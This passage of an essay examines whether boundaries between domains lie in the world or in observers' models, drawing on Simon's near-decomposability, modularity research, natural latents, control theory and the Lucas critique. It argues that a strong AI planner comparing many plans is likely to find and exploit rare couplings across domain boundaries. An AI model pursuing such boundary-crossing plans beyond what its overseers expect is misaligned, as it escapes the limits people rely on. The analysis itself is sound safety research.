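Some evidence suggests that the divisions between jobs are growing. *Longitudinal Complex Dynamics of Labour Markets Reveal Increasing Polarisation* (2022) used modularity to compare successive editions of the US government's dictionary of occupations. Modularity depends on the size of a network, so any change between editions could partly come from the number of occupations listed. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether jobs that need one skill usually need another as well, but not the other way round. Most jobs that need programming also need mathematics, for example, but many jobs that need mathematics do not need programming. Repeating this for every pair of skills gave a nested structure, in which many specialised skills rest on more general ones. This structure became more nested between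 2005 and 2019 on several measures.

Data on jobs come closer than citations to measuring a boundary for planning, because workers want higher wages and many of them try to cross. Rahwan and colleagues found that workers who rely on physical skills tend to get stuck in jobs that use those skills. Jobs on the other side of the boundary pay better, so V_all is higher than V_in, and these workers are held back largely by the difficulty of moving. Hosseinioun and colleagues' results suggest that much of this difficulty comes from lacking general skills. The extra pay for specialised skills that build on general ones almost disappears after allowing for the general skills a job requires, and poor English can keep recent immigrants out of jobs whose specialised skills depend on it. An AI system that already reads, writes and reasons well does not have to learn those general skills again for each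 new domain, so people's difficulty in moving between jobs is weak evidence that such a system would stay in one domain.

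## Do the boundaries lie in the world or in our models of it?

The boundaries between the parts of a complex system may depend partly on the limits of the people who study it. Simon raised this doubt himself in 1962, after arguing that near-decomposability makes complex systems easier to understand. If the world contains important systems that are complex but not hierarchic, he wrote, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following all their interactions would take more memory and calculation than people are capable of.

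Simon left open whether people can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because they miss the parts that are not. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, but perhaps not all of it.

Simon's remarks about drawing suggest how the boundaries could instead lie in our models. Most people who draw a face outline the head, add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then add pupils and lashes. Simon thought they remember faces the same way, like a list of topics and subtopics. Such a list records how a pupil sits in its eye and how the eye sits in the face, but not how the pupil lines up with the corner of the mouth, so people without training tend to lose that kind of relation. An observer with this sort of memory would report few links between the details of different parts, whether or not the links existed.

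A planner with more memory and better instruments than ours would still encounter any boundary that lies in the world, but might not notice one that exists only because people overlook things.

### Two watchmakers

Simon's main argument that the boundaries lie in the world is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down unfinished, for instance to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, which makes 111 assemblies in all. When he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each part added, Tempus completes only about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora completes nine in ten of the assemblies he starts.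 Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

The exact ratio is nearer 2,000, because Simon charged Hora about five parts' work for each attempt, and nine attempts in ten go all the way to the tenth part. The ratio also depends heavily on the phone. Counting each attempt to add a part as one step gives these averages:

| Chance of interruption per part | Tempus, steps per watch | Hora, steps per watch | Tempus ÷ Hora |
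|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |
| none | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.90 |

Below about one interruption in 5,000 parts, Tempus is faster, since Hora has 110 extra pieces to join.

Simon meant the parable as a model of evolution with no designer. Parts enter a small space at a steady rate, and each time there is some chance that they scatter before the next arrives, unless they have already formed something stable. He did not take the figure of 4,000 seriously for biology. He concluded that hierarchies are so common in nature because most other complex forms would take too long to evolve. The argument therefore applies to things that formed without a plan and under constant disturbance. It gives much less reason to expect parts in something that an undisturbed designer built to a plan.

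Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, consider the objection that watches do not reproduce and that evolution does not assemble organisms piece by piece. They reply that Simon's point is about stability. Evolution can build, regulate and repair nearly independent parts without disturbing the rest, so one should expect such parts wherever something improbable has survived random shocks. They support this with research by Réka Albert and colleagues (2000) on networks that keep working when they lose nodes at random. But Albert's networks were robust because of a few highly connected hubs, and they broke up quickly when those hubs were deliberately removed, so surviving random damage is weak evidence that a system can survive a planned attack.

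Stability does not require parts within parts, either. The biologist Stuart Kauffman simulated large networks of genes that switch one another on and off, without assembling the networks from stable pieces. When each gene was controlled by about two others chosen at random, the networks tended to settle into short repeating cycles and usually returned to them after a small disturbance.

Even where Hora's method is the right model of how a thing was assembled, it doesn't show how strongly the parts interact afterwards. His finished watch keeps time only if all its subassemblies mesh, and a fault in one stops the whole watch. A system built from stable subassemblies can therefore have parts that depend on one another completely.

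Simon's remarks on chemical bonds are better evidence for weak coupling, because the strength of a bond doesn't depend on an observer's memory. An atom can form only a few strong bonds. In a water molecule, the hydrogen and oxygen use up all of theirs on each other, so only weaker forces act between one molecule and the next. Simon gave the strength of a typical covalent bond, which holds the molecule together, as 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and that of a hydrogen bond, which acts between molecules, as about 10. Similarly, electrical forces are far stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges cancel inside small bodies, which leaves gravity to govern the planets.

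Simon extended the idea to people. A person can carry on only one conversation at a time and keep only so many friends, so strong ties to a few people limit their ties to others. In this case, the boundary is real but depends on the members' limits. An AI system that runs thousands of copies can carry on thousands of conversations at once, so it doesn't share the limit of one conversation at a time.

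### Dividing a problem to solve it faster

People also divide problems because it saves work, even when the parts interact. Suppose a car maker has 100 possible engines and 100 possible bodies. The best engine adds 50 points to the car's score and the best body adds 50. But one engine that adds 45 and one body that adds 40 work well together and add another 25, for a total of 110. Two departments working separately need 200 tests and end up with a car that scores 100. Neither can then improve the car alone, because switching to the 45-point engine lowers the score by 5 and switching to the 40-point body lowers it by 10. Finding the 110-point car may require testing all 10,000 combinations.

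Koen Frenken, Luigi Marengo and Marco Valente (1999), in *Interdependencies, Nearly-Decomposability and Adaptation*, simulated this kind of trade-off. Their problem solvers faced many interdependent choices, which each solver split into blocks and tried to improve one block at a time. Solvers whose blocks were large enough to contain all the important interactions could reach the best answer, but slowly. Those with smaller blocks improved quickly, then got stuck at good but suboptimal answers. Because speed counts when solvers compete, a population can come to consist largely of solvers who treat the problem as more separable than it is. An observer who saw how they divided the problem would be wrong to conclude that it separates that neatly.

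Other simulations show a limit on how freely someone can choose the parts, because the wrong boundaries lead to worse designs. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal (2004) simulated a product with a true set of modules and let its designers work with more or fewer modules than that. Designers with too few modules searched little and settled early on inferior designs. Designers with too many did even worse, because each team kept making changes that suited its own module but disrupted the others, which then changed in response, so the product kept changing without improving.

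### Networks that grow modules

If parts come from the needs of a searcher, they should appear under some conditions and not others. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005) by evolving four-input circuits of simple logic gates on a computer. One goal was to detect when the first two inputs differed from each other and the last two also differed. When this goal stayed fixed, the circuits that evolved worked but had tangled wiring and no clear parts. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and a similar one, in which it was enough for either pair to differ. The circuits developed one module for each pair and another that combined their outputs, and they adapted to each switch within a few generations. Switching between goals that shared no subproblems did not have this effect.

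In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved modular neural networks without changing the goal. The networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both sides. Selection rewarded only correct answers in one set of runs, and also favoured networks with fewer connections in the other. After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score, Q, was 0.18 in the first set and 0.42 in the second. Networks in the second set put the left and right halves of the problem into separate modules in 56 per cent of runs, while those in the first set never did. The second set also performed better and adapted faster to new tasks.

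In both experiments the researchers built the task out of separable pieces, so the modules matched something in the environment. But the same task produced tangled networks when the goal stayed the same and connections carried no penalty. Animals have changing goals, and their nerves and blood vessels take a lot of energy to build and maintain, so there is good reason to expect modules in animals. This gives us little reason to expect modules in a system optimized for one fixed goal with little penalty on connections.

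### Levels, thickets and scales

Philosophers of science have looked for positions between the view that a system's parts exist independently of us and the view that we impose them. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt holds the one closest to Simon's. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), he counts a thing as real if people can detect it in several independent ways, since they are unlikely to be wrong in all of them. He defines levels, such as those of atoms, cells and organisms, roughly as "local maxima of regularity and predictability". On a plot of how regularly things behave against their size, the levels are the peaks.

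Wimsatt argues that the peaks are not a convention, since nature does not follow a tidier scheme in which every doubling counts as a new level. An embryo fits this scheme at first because its cells divide in two. But the cells soon specialise, some die, and different lines divide at different rates. Large organisms do not tend to have a number of cells close to a power of two, and their working units do not come in doublings either.

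Wimsatt also noticed that the boundaries between levels are imperfect. He helped to write software for the HP-41C, a programmable calculator whose designers had closed off part of its memory from users. A fault in some early models let users build unintended instructions, which gave access to the closed memory even on models without the fault. Users gained speed and new abilities, such as control over single dots on the printer, but also new ways to crash the machine. The barrier was effectively perfect for people doing sums but failed for people who searched for a way around it.

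Living things search in this way too. According to Wimsatt, organisms evolve to make their prey predictable and themselves unpredictable to predators, and they use information from any level where they can find it. This links the levels and blurs the boundaries between them. He thinks that in complicated organisms, neatly ordered levels give way to what he calls perspectives, such as anatomy, physiology and genetics. Each perspective divides an organism into parts and is enough on its own to solve some problems, but the parts of one do not fit inside the parts of another. When too many problems need several perspectives at once, the boundaries between perspectives break down as well, leaving a "causal thicket". Wimsatt puts most of the neurophysiological, psychological and social world in this category. If he is right, boundaries are clearest among atoms and molecules and least clear in the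 fields where an AI system would deal with people.

In *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, Potochnik and McGill (2012) reject universal levels. They accept that every whole has parts, but deny that the parts always belong to the next level down. An ecosystem, for example, contains both populations of animals and molecules of waste. They also reject the idea, suggested by Simon's account of time-scales, that larger things always change more slowly. A whole population can die out suddenly, while a new complex of genes may take thousands of generations to evolve.

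They propose scale as a replacement. Unlike a level, scale is continuous, and where to draw a line along it depends on the question. A squirrel is about 0.1 metres high and an oak about 10. For someone who studies how the two species move north as the climate warms, the difference hardly matters, because squirrels carry the acorns and both spread at similar rates. For someone who studies why oaks drop nearly all their acorns in occasional bursts, it matters a great deal, because one squirrel cannot eat enough acorns to affect an oak's evolution but a population can. In another of their cases, the correlation between two species of birds changes from negative to positive as the plot gets larger. The two are rarely found together within 10 metres, because they compete for nest sites, but over 10 kilometres they tend to be common in the same places, because both prefer coniferous forest.

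Povich and Craver keep levels but confine them to one mechanism at a time. A part is at a lower level than the whole whose work it contributes to, and there is no general answer to whether a horse is at a higher level than a hippocampus, a structure in the brain. The number of levels in a system therefore has to be found case by case. This view is compatible with Potochnik and McGill's main complaint, and it leaves Simon's claim about any particular system as open to measurement as before.

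Where a system's boundary lies can depend on time-scale as well as size. Causal models treat some variables as exogenous, meaning that they influence the system but nothing in the system influences them. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, shows by example that whether a variable is exogenous depends on the time-scale. Over a few harvests, rainfall affects how much wheat grows, but the wheat does not affect the rainfall. Over a century, farming affects the climate, so rainfall becomes part of the system.

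He also uses a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain, which Simon and Yumi Iwasaki had analysed in 1994. Suppose that 10 litres a minute flow in and 10 flow out, and somebody makes the drain a fifth larger. At first 12 litres a minute flow out. The water level then falls, the pressure drops with it, and the outflow returns to 10. The size of the drain controls the outflow in the short run, but only the tap controls it in the long run, so someone who wants a larger flow all day should open the tap rather than widen the drain. The planner chooses the time-scale, and the physics of the bathtub then determines whether to adjust the drain or the tap.

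In his introduction to Simon's paper, Cilliers suggested calling complex systems "decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time". The bathtub and the birds give this remark a definite meaning, since the same system can be decomposed for one question but not for another.

Observers are also influenced by their period. *Simon on Hierarchy* (Foss, 2006) summarises a historical critique by Philip Agre. Agre read Simon's paper as a product of its time and as a reply to general systems theory, a movement that gave self-organisation priority over hierarchy. In 1962 the historian Alfred Chandler published a study of firms that had reorganised themselves into divisions, and Robert McNamara was running the US defence department using quantitative analysis. Agre argued that the patterns Simon described "became visible within the larger context of the time". This is a good reason to be suspicious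 when Simon finds hierarchy in companies and governments, but it has little force against his chemical examples, because the strength of a covalent bond doesn't depend on the period.

### Would differently built minds find the same parts?

Some AI safety researchers hope to prove that certain summaries of the world do not depend on the observer. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most details of a system have no effect far away, the information that does matter there fits into a much smaller summary, and most minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries. If so, people could expect an AI to share their concept of a tree or a person, and could refer to that concept when giving the AI goals.

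Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a theorem about this in *Natural Latents* (2025). It concerns two agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. The theorem divides the observations into two parts. If neither part gives any information about the other once the first agent's latent is known, and the second agent's latent can be worked out from either part alone, then the second latent can be worked out from the first.

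The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Fix the value of the first latent. The two parts are now independent, yet each of them determines the second latent. Something that two independent quantities both determine cannot vary, so the second latent has only one possible value. If a single latent meets both conditions, Wentworth and Lorell call it natural, and any two natural latents for the same observations carry the same information. The result also holds approximately. Let m be the information that the parts still share once the first latent is known, and r the uncertainty that remains about the second latent after seeing either part, both in bits. Then someone who knows the first latent is left with at most

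m + 2r

bits of uncertainty about the second.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, with either bias equally likely, and is flipped 2,000 times. Once an observer knows which kind of coin it is, the first 1,000 flips give no further information about the last 1,000. Either half alone also identifies the coin, with about a one in ten billion chance of error. So any mind that predicts the flips correctly and has a variable that explains why the halves resemble each other has, in effect, the concept of which coin it is. With only three flips in each half, a guess from one half is wrong 35 per cent of the time. The formula then allows about 1.8 bits of uncertainty about a one-bit question, so it guarantees nothing.

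These conditions leave much of Simon's doubt unresolved. The theorem shows that minds will agree about natural latents if a system has them, but not that a given system has them. It requires both agents to make the same predictions, so it does not cover a case where one has finer instruments and predicts better. It also requires someone to divide the observations into parts first, and two minds that divided the same flips or the same forest differently would have to check the conditions again for each division. Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, criticised Wentworth's earlier theorems because they applied only in idealised limits and because the broader hypothesis had little experimental support. The approximate version answers much of the first criticism, but answering the second requires experiments on actual minds and machines.

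Natural latents are also summaries for prediction. Two observers who know which coin is being flipped have all the information they need to forecast the flips, but that information doesn't include how to bend the coin. A planner who wants more heads might care most about the metal, which the shared summary leaves out.

### What a less limited planner would inherit

How strongly one thing affects another, at a given scale and over a given time, is a fact about the world, but how much error is acceptable depends on the planner and its stakes. Potochnik and McGill similarly say that differences in scale do not depend on anyone's interests, though the choice of where to draw lines does. A tourist changing £500 loses five pence if the exchange rate worsens by 0.01 per cent, while a bank changing £500 million loses £50,000, so the tourist can reasonably leave the cause of that change out of a model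 and the bank cannot.

The effort of searching also depends on the planner. In the car example, testing every combination takes 9,800 more tests than letting the departments work separately, and it gains 10 points. The extra testing is worthwhile only if the effort of each test is worth less than about a thousandth of a point. The engine and the body interact to the same degree for every car maker, but a firm that builds prototypes has to treat them as separate, while one with a fast and accurate simulator does not.

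A stronger planner would still have to divide its problems somewhere. With ten components and 100 options for each, there are 10²⁰ complete designs, as many as there are settings on Simon's ten-dial safe. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than 3,000 years. Testing the components one at a time takes 1,000 tests, testing every pair with the rest held fixed takes 450,000, and testing every trio takes 120 million. A planner that can run a million tests a day would finish the pairs in less than a day and the trios in about four months. It would find interactions that a human team didn't have time to look for, but it would still ignore those that need four components at once, because testing for them would also take too long.

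## Do weak couplings stay weak when an agent acts on the system?

A planner that divides its problem into parts also acts on those parts, and its actions can change how strongly they are coupled. Ando and Simon's theorem doesn't cover this, because its coefficients never change and nobody chooses anything. Control engineers describe a system with a controller as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x lists the state (four temperatures, for instance), A is the table of coefficients, u lists the controller's actions and B records what each action does. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations. If the policy is u = −Kx, where K is a table of gains that set how strongly the controller reacts to each quantity, the equation becomes dx/dt = (A − BK)x. Each policy therefore gives the system a different table of coefficients, and possibly a different ε.

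In the building with four cubicles, suppose someone puts a heater in A1 and connects it to the thermometer in B1, so that A1 warms by an extra 0.5 degrees per unit of time for every degree the thermometer shows. The entry that links B1 to A1 rises from 0.01 to 0.51. The coupling is now about fifty times stronger although the walls haven't changed, so it is policy-dependent.

### When ignoring the coupling is cheap

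Suppose two machines stand side by side, each with its own cooler, and both are one degree too hot. Each machine heats the other at a rate of ε degrees per unit of time for every degree of excess. An engineer wants to minimize the squared excess temperature plus the squared cooling effort, totaled over time. If the engineer ignores ε, the best rule is to cool each machine at a rate equal to its own excess, which gives a total of 1/(1 − ε) per machine. The best rule that allows for the coupling gives ε + √(1 + ε²).

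| ε | Cost if the engineer ignores the coupling | Lowest possible cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0101 | 1.0100 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 1.111 | 1.105 | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 24% |
| 1 | unlimited | 2.41 | unlimited |

For small ε, ignoring the coupling adds a loss of about ε²/2, so a coupling ten times weaker adds about a hundred times less. Ignoring the coupling makes the gain wrong by an amount proportional to ε, and because the loss curve is almost flat near the best policy, that error adds a loss proportional to ε².

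Kokotovic, Perkins and colleagues (1969), in *ε-coupling method for near-optimum design of large-scale linear systems*, established this for linear systems with quadratic costs like the engineer's. If the gains are calculated with corrections up to order m in ε, performance matches the optimum through order 2m + 1. With no corrections (m = 0), the loss begins at ε². *Optimal value functions for weakly coupled systems* (2011) shows that the lowest achievable cost itself nearly splits into one piece per part if the coupling is small and the solution for the separate parts is not very sensitive to changes in the coefficients.

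The result fails in the last row of the table, where ε = 1 and the coolers remove heat exactly as fast as the machines add it to each other, so neither machine cools down. In *An Embedding Approach for Solving Riccati Equations* (1969), D'Ans warned that a controller designed for separate parts may be far from the best one at full coupling, and may even make the system unstable. In one example, D'Ans divided a 220-kilovolt cable on paper into two halves, although the coupling between the halves was about as strong as some of the coupling within them. The gain on the voltage nearest the controller was two thirds of its correct value, and second-order corrections raised it only to 77 per cent.

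Control can also strengthen a separation. If ε = 0.01 and one machine starts a degree too hot while the other starts at the right temperature, the second machine never becomes more than 0.004 degrees too hot with both coolers running. Without the coolers, the second machine would be 1.2 degrees too hot after 100 units of time.

### Planning one region at a time

Computer scientists have similar guarantees for Markov decision problems, in which an agent collects rewards as it moves among states and its actions affect the chances of reaching each next state. Parr (1998), in *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, calls two regions weakly coupled if few states connect them, as a door connects an office to a corridor. This differs from having a small ε, because what lies beyond the door may still matter a great deal to the agent.

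Parr's method prepares a set of policies for each region and combines them afterwards. In a room with a reward in the middle and one exit, the agent should go to the reward if little of value lies beyond the exit, and leave if a lot does. A few policies are therefore enough for that room, whatever the rest of the building contains. If, for every value the exits might have, the set includes a policy that changing one action would improve by at most δ, then the combined plan is within δ/(1 − β) of the best possible, where β is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. With δ at 1 and β at 0.95, the plan is within 20 of the best possible.

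Meeting the condition can take many policies because the set must cover every possible combination of exit values. If those values range from 0 to 100, the simplest way to cover them to within 1 takes 10,000 policies for a room with two exits and 100 million for a room with four. Parr gives a way to add policies only where the existing ones do worst, but some problems may still need exponentially many. The agent must also still take the outside into account, though only as one number per exit.

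Influence-based abstraction does something similar when other agents act outside the agent's immediate surroundings. The agent models those surroundings in detail and predicts only the few outside variables that directly affect them. For a traffic light, these are the cars about to arrive on the roads leading to its junction. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives the example of a waiter who may need to know only how long a dish will take, not how the cook makes it. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that a plan made with the exact prediction is as good as one made with a model of the whole system.

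The proof takes the policies of the other agents as given. It also needs the exact prediction, which is usually too hard to compute, and *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models* (2025) notes that even identifying and tracking every influence can be prohibitive. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, worked out what an approximate prediction can cost. The loss is at most

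2h²|R| × (largest prediction error)

where h is the number of steps in the plan and |R| is the largest reward or penalty per step. The error is the sum of the differences between predicted and true probabilities, and the largest one counts, over every history the agent could observe. If the true chance that a car arrives is 30.5 per cent and the prediction is 30 per cent, the error is 0.01. For a plan of 100 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 200, which is the entire distance between the worst and best possible totals. The bound therefore guarantees something only if the largest error is below 1/h.

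In practice the loss can be much smaller. Congeduti and colleagues simulated a network of four traffic lights, a pair of firefighters, and a rover that gets route plans from a satellite. They found that the average error, which is easy to measure, was a good indicator of the loss.

But an average depends on which situations come up, and the agent's policy helps to determine that. Cars that leave one junction in Congeduti and colleagues' road network may come back by another road, so a light that clears its queue faster also changes how many cars arrive later. In *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict outside influences, using data from an exploratory policy. They pointed out that the network fits that policy, and that its predictions may fail once the trained agent behaves differently. The network can also learn correlations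 that exist only because of how the exploratory policy acted. They proved that a predictor stays valid under every policy that relies on local observations if its inputs are local variables that together contain all the local information about the influence. With finite data, a network may not learn to rely on those variables alone.

The problem grows when many agents learn at once, because each agent's surroundings include the others. Suau, He and colleagues (2022) argue in *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* that the models predicting this outside influence often don't need frequent retraining, because similar policies tend to affect neighbours in similar ways. They also proved that an outdated prediction leaves the best plan unchanged if the best action beats the second best by a wide enough margin. Both arguments are reasonable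 for agents that change a little at a time, but they apply much less to an agent that switches to a very different policy.

### A heating system wired backwards

Heat flows from warm to cold in a building left to itself, so its temperatures even out however strong the coupling between floors is. Bousquet and Slotine imagined an air-conditioning unit in their building, which had two floors with two rooms each. The unit was meant to bring two rooms, one above the other, to the same temperature, but someone had swapped the thermostats. It therefore moved heat from the colder room to the warmer one, half as strongly as heat leaked from warm to cold between the other two rooms.

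Suppose the upper floor is warmer, the leak is on the left and the faulty unit is on the right. Heat leaks down on the left, and the unit pumps heat up on the right. If the rooms on each floor mix quickly, the temperature gap between floors is about the same on both sides, and more heat flows down than up because the leak is twice as strong. But the unit keeps widening the gap on the right. Once that gap is more than twice the left-hand gap, more heat flows up than down, and the floors' average temperatures move further apart.

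If rooms on the same floor exchange heat at rate 1 and all flows are proportional to temperature differences, the right-hand gap is about 1.16 times the left-hand one at ε = 0.1. It is twice as large at ε = 0.5, where stability ends, and would be about 3.3 times as large at ε = 1. Bousquet and Slotine proved that the floors behave as separate parts when ε is below √2/7, or about 0.2. In their simulations, which used slightly irregular heat flows, the floors did so at half that limit. At 2.5 times the limit, about 0.5, the building had several equilibria, so its final temperatures depended on its starting temperatures. At five times the limit, it was often unstable. The floors still behaved as separate parts well above 0.2, so that figure is a safe limit rather than the exact point of failure.

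### Vibrations that the controller leaves out

A controller can also create coupling where there was none. A beam vibrates in many patterns, called modes, and in an ideal, frictionless beam each mode runs independently of the others. Balas (1981), in *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis*, studied the problem for a proposed orbiting solar power station, a huge, flexible structure that would have had to keep a microwave beam pointed at the Earth. If its computer tried to follow too many modes, its commands would arrive late and could make the vibrations worse, so designers had to leave some modes out of the model.

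The sensors still pick up the modes omitted from the controller's model, and the actuators still excite them. Balas called these effects observation spillover and control spillover. Together they form a feedback loop that the model doesn't include.

Suppose a beam is supported at both ends, with a sensor three tenths of the way along and an actuator one fifth of the way along. The actuator pushes against the velocity the sensor measures. This drains energy from vibration modes in which the two points move in the same direction, and adds energy to modes in which they move in opposite directions. The effect on each mode is proportional to the product of the mode's displacements at the two points.

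| Mode | Size at actuator | Size at sensor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.35 |

A controller designed from a model of a beam's first three vibration modes damps all the vibration in that model. On the real beam, it also feeds energy into the fourth mode, which grows unless natural friction removes the energy faster. Doubling the gain damps the first three modes faster but also doubles the energy fed into the fourth. Filtering the fourth mode out of the sensor's signal breaks this feedback loop, and the actuator's remaining push on that mode is then usually harmless.

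### A controller that raises its own gain

Adaptive controllers adjust their gains as they run, which lets them work on systems that nobody has measured precisely. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed that these controllers can destroy the separation their design relies on.

Their test system has a slow part, whose output fades at rate 1 when left alone, and a fast part that fades at rate 15. The designer's model leaves out the fast part, which seems reasonable because it fades fifteen times faster. In the model, a controller with gain K makes the output fade at rate 1 + 2K, so raising the gain always speeds up the fading and never causes instability. The full system, however, is unstable at any fixed gain above about 17. The design calls for a gain of 1 and the controller starts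 at 0.65, both apparently well below that limit.

In one run the controller had to hold the output at zero against a constant disturbance of 3 units. Once the output settles, the remaining error is 3/(1 + 2K). The controller raises K at a rate equal to the square of the error, since any error counts as a sign that the gain is too low. A constant disturbance always leaves some error, so K never stops rising:

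dK/dt = 9/(1 + 2K)²

Solving this equation gives approximately these values.

| Time (seconds) | Gain K | Remaining error | Rate of the slow part under control, 1 + 2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.37 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 0.17 | 17.6 |
| 400 | 13.4 | 0.11 | 27.9 |
| 800 | 17.0 | 0.09 | 35.1 |

After about a minute, the "slow" part would be faster than the part the designer left out for being fast. The time scales were separate when the system was left alone, but the controller removed that separation. The error keeps shrinking as this happens, so someone who judged the controller by its error would think it was improving until the gain passed 17. In Rohrs and colleagues' simulation, the output also settled for a long time, with a small error, before it became unstable.

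A weaker disturbance only delays the instability. The time it takes to appear is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so reducing the disturbance from 3 to 0.3 would increase that time from 13 minutes to about 22 hours. Rohrs and colleagues found the same drift with oscillating disturbances at every frequency they tried. They also found a faster way to make the system unstable. At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the full system's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections push the wrong way. A command signal oscillating at this frequency made the system unstable within 20 seconds, while a slightly larger one at half the frequency did not.

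### What the repairs cost

Engineers had reason to take this seriously, because an unstable adaptive controller had contributed to the crash of a NASA X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s. Filters help with spillover, but they did not solve this problem. Rohrs and colleagues reported that filtering the output left it unchanged, and that filtering the error only moved the dangerous signal to a lower frequency. In a commentary printed with their paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström suggested checking whether the incoming signal is informative enough to learn from. If it isn't, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting.

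Another repair is to pull the gain back as it grows. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, added a term that does this, with a strength ν (nu), to the controller in Rohrs and colleagues' example. When the controller adapts very fast, the system is stable if ν is above 0.117, and it has a comfortable safety margin at 0.426. In the run with the constant disturbance, a ν of 0.426 would stop the gain at about 2.3, far below 17. But it would also leave an error of about 0.53 instead of letting it fall to 0.09, and when the controller has to follow a steady command, the output settles about 10 per cent short of it.

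Nguyen could calculate the minimum ν because the omitted part was known. For systems that would be unstable without adaptation, ν also has a maximum, which depends on how wrong the model might be. Nguyen concedes that such repairs do not entirely remove the danger when the nature of the uncertainty is not fully known. So a designer can usually restore the separation by making the controller gentler, but needs to know something about what the model omits to decide how gentle to make it. The controller's error doesn't reveal the limit on the gain, because the error keeps falling as the gain approaches that limit.

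### When people respond to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the same point about economic policy, in what is now called the Lucas critique. Governments chose policies using economists' estimates of the relationships between quantities such as inflation and unemployment. Lucas objected that these relationships depended on how people expected the government to behave, so a change of policy could change them.

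Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent minus half the difference between actual and expected inflation. For years people expect 2 per cent inflation, and the actual rate varies between 1 and 3 per cent. In the data, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government that trusts this pattern raises inflation to 6 per cent to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent, and at first it succeeds. But once people expect 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and inflation stays at 6. The estimated coefficient could not predict the new policy's lasting effect because it was accurate only while expected inflation stayed at 2 per cent.

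How far the coefficients move depends on the policy. If inflation rises to 3 per cent for one year, few people will revise their expectations and the old estimate will work well enough, just as Suau and colleagues expect similar policies to have similar effects on the neighbours. For larger changes, Lucas proposed modelling what people want and what constrains them, assuming that these stay the same when policy changes. Economists who do this have to describe how households and firms make decisions, which a forecast under an unchanged policy can leave out.

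## Why does a strong search find the rare couplings between domains?

The government in Lucas's argument changed one policy, but a capable planner compares many plans and keeps the one that scores best. The more plans it compares, the more likely the chosen plan is to use a rare coupling between domains. Optimization pressure is how strongly a search selects the best-scoring option, and the number of plans compared is a simple measure of it.

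Suppose one plan in 10,000 uses a coupling across the boundary of a domain, and every such plan scores above all the plans that stay inside. The best of N randomly drawn plans then stays inside only if all N do, so the chance that it crosses is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

| Plans compared | Chance that the best one crosses the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
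| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

Suppose a forecaster ignores the coupling. The forecast is then wrong by 50 points for plans that cross and exactly right for all others. The error averages 0.005 points over all plans, but for the best of 100,000 plans it is almost certainly 50. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, because 1,000 random plans have a 90 per cent chance of including none that cross.

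The assumption that every crossing plan beats every non-crossing plan is strong. Suppose instead that plan scores follow a bell curve and that crossing adds a fixed bonus. The bonus and the scores below are in standard deviations.

| Plans scoring at least this far above average | Share that cross, with a bonus of 1 | Share that cross, with a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 33% |
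| 5 | 1.1% | 89% |

With the bonus of 3, the best plan found usually crosses between domains once the search has compared a few hundred thousand plans. With the bonus of 1, a random search would have to compare around 10²¹ plans before the best had an even chance of crossing. Random search is therefore unlikely to exploit a rare coupling that adds little, so the size of the gain matters as much as its rarity.

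### How large the rare gains are

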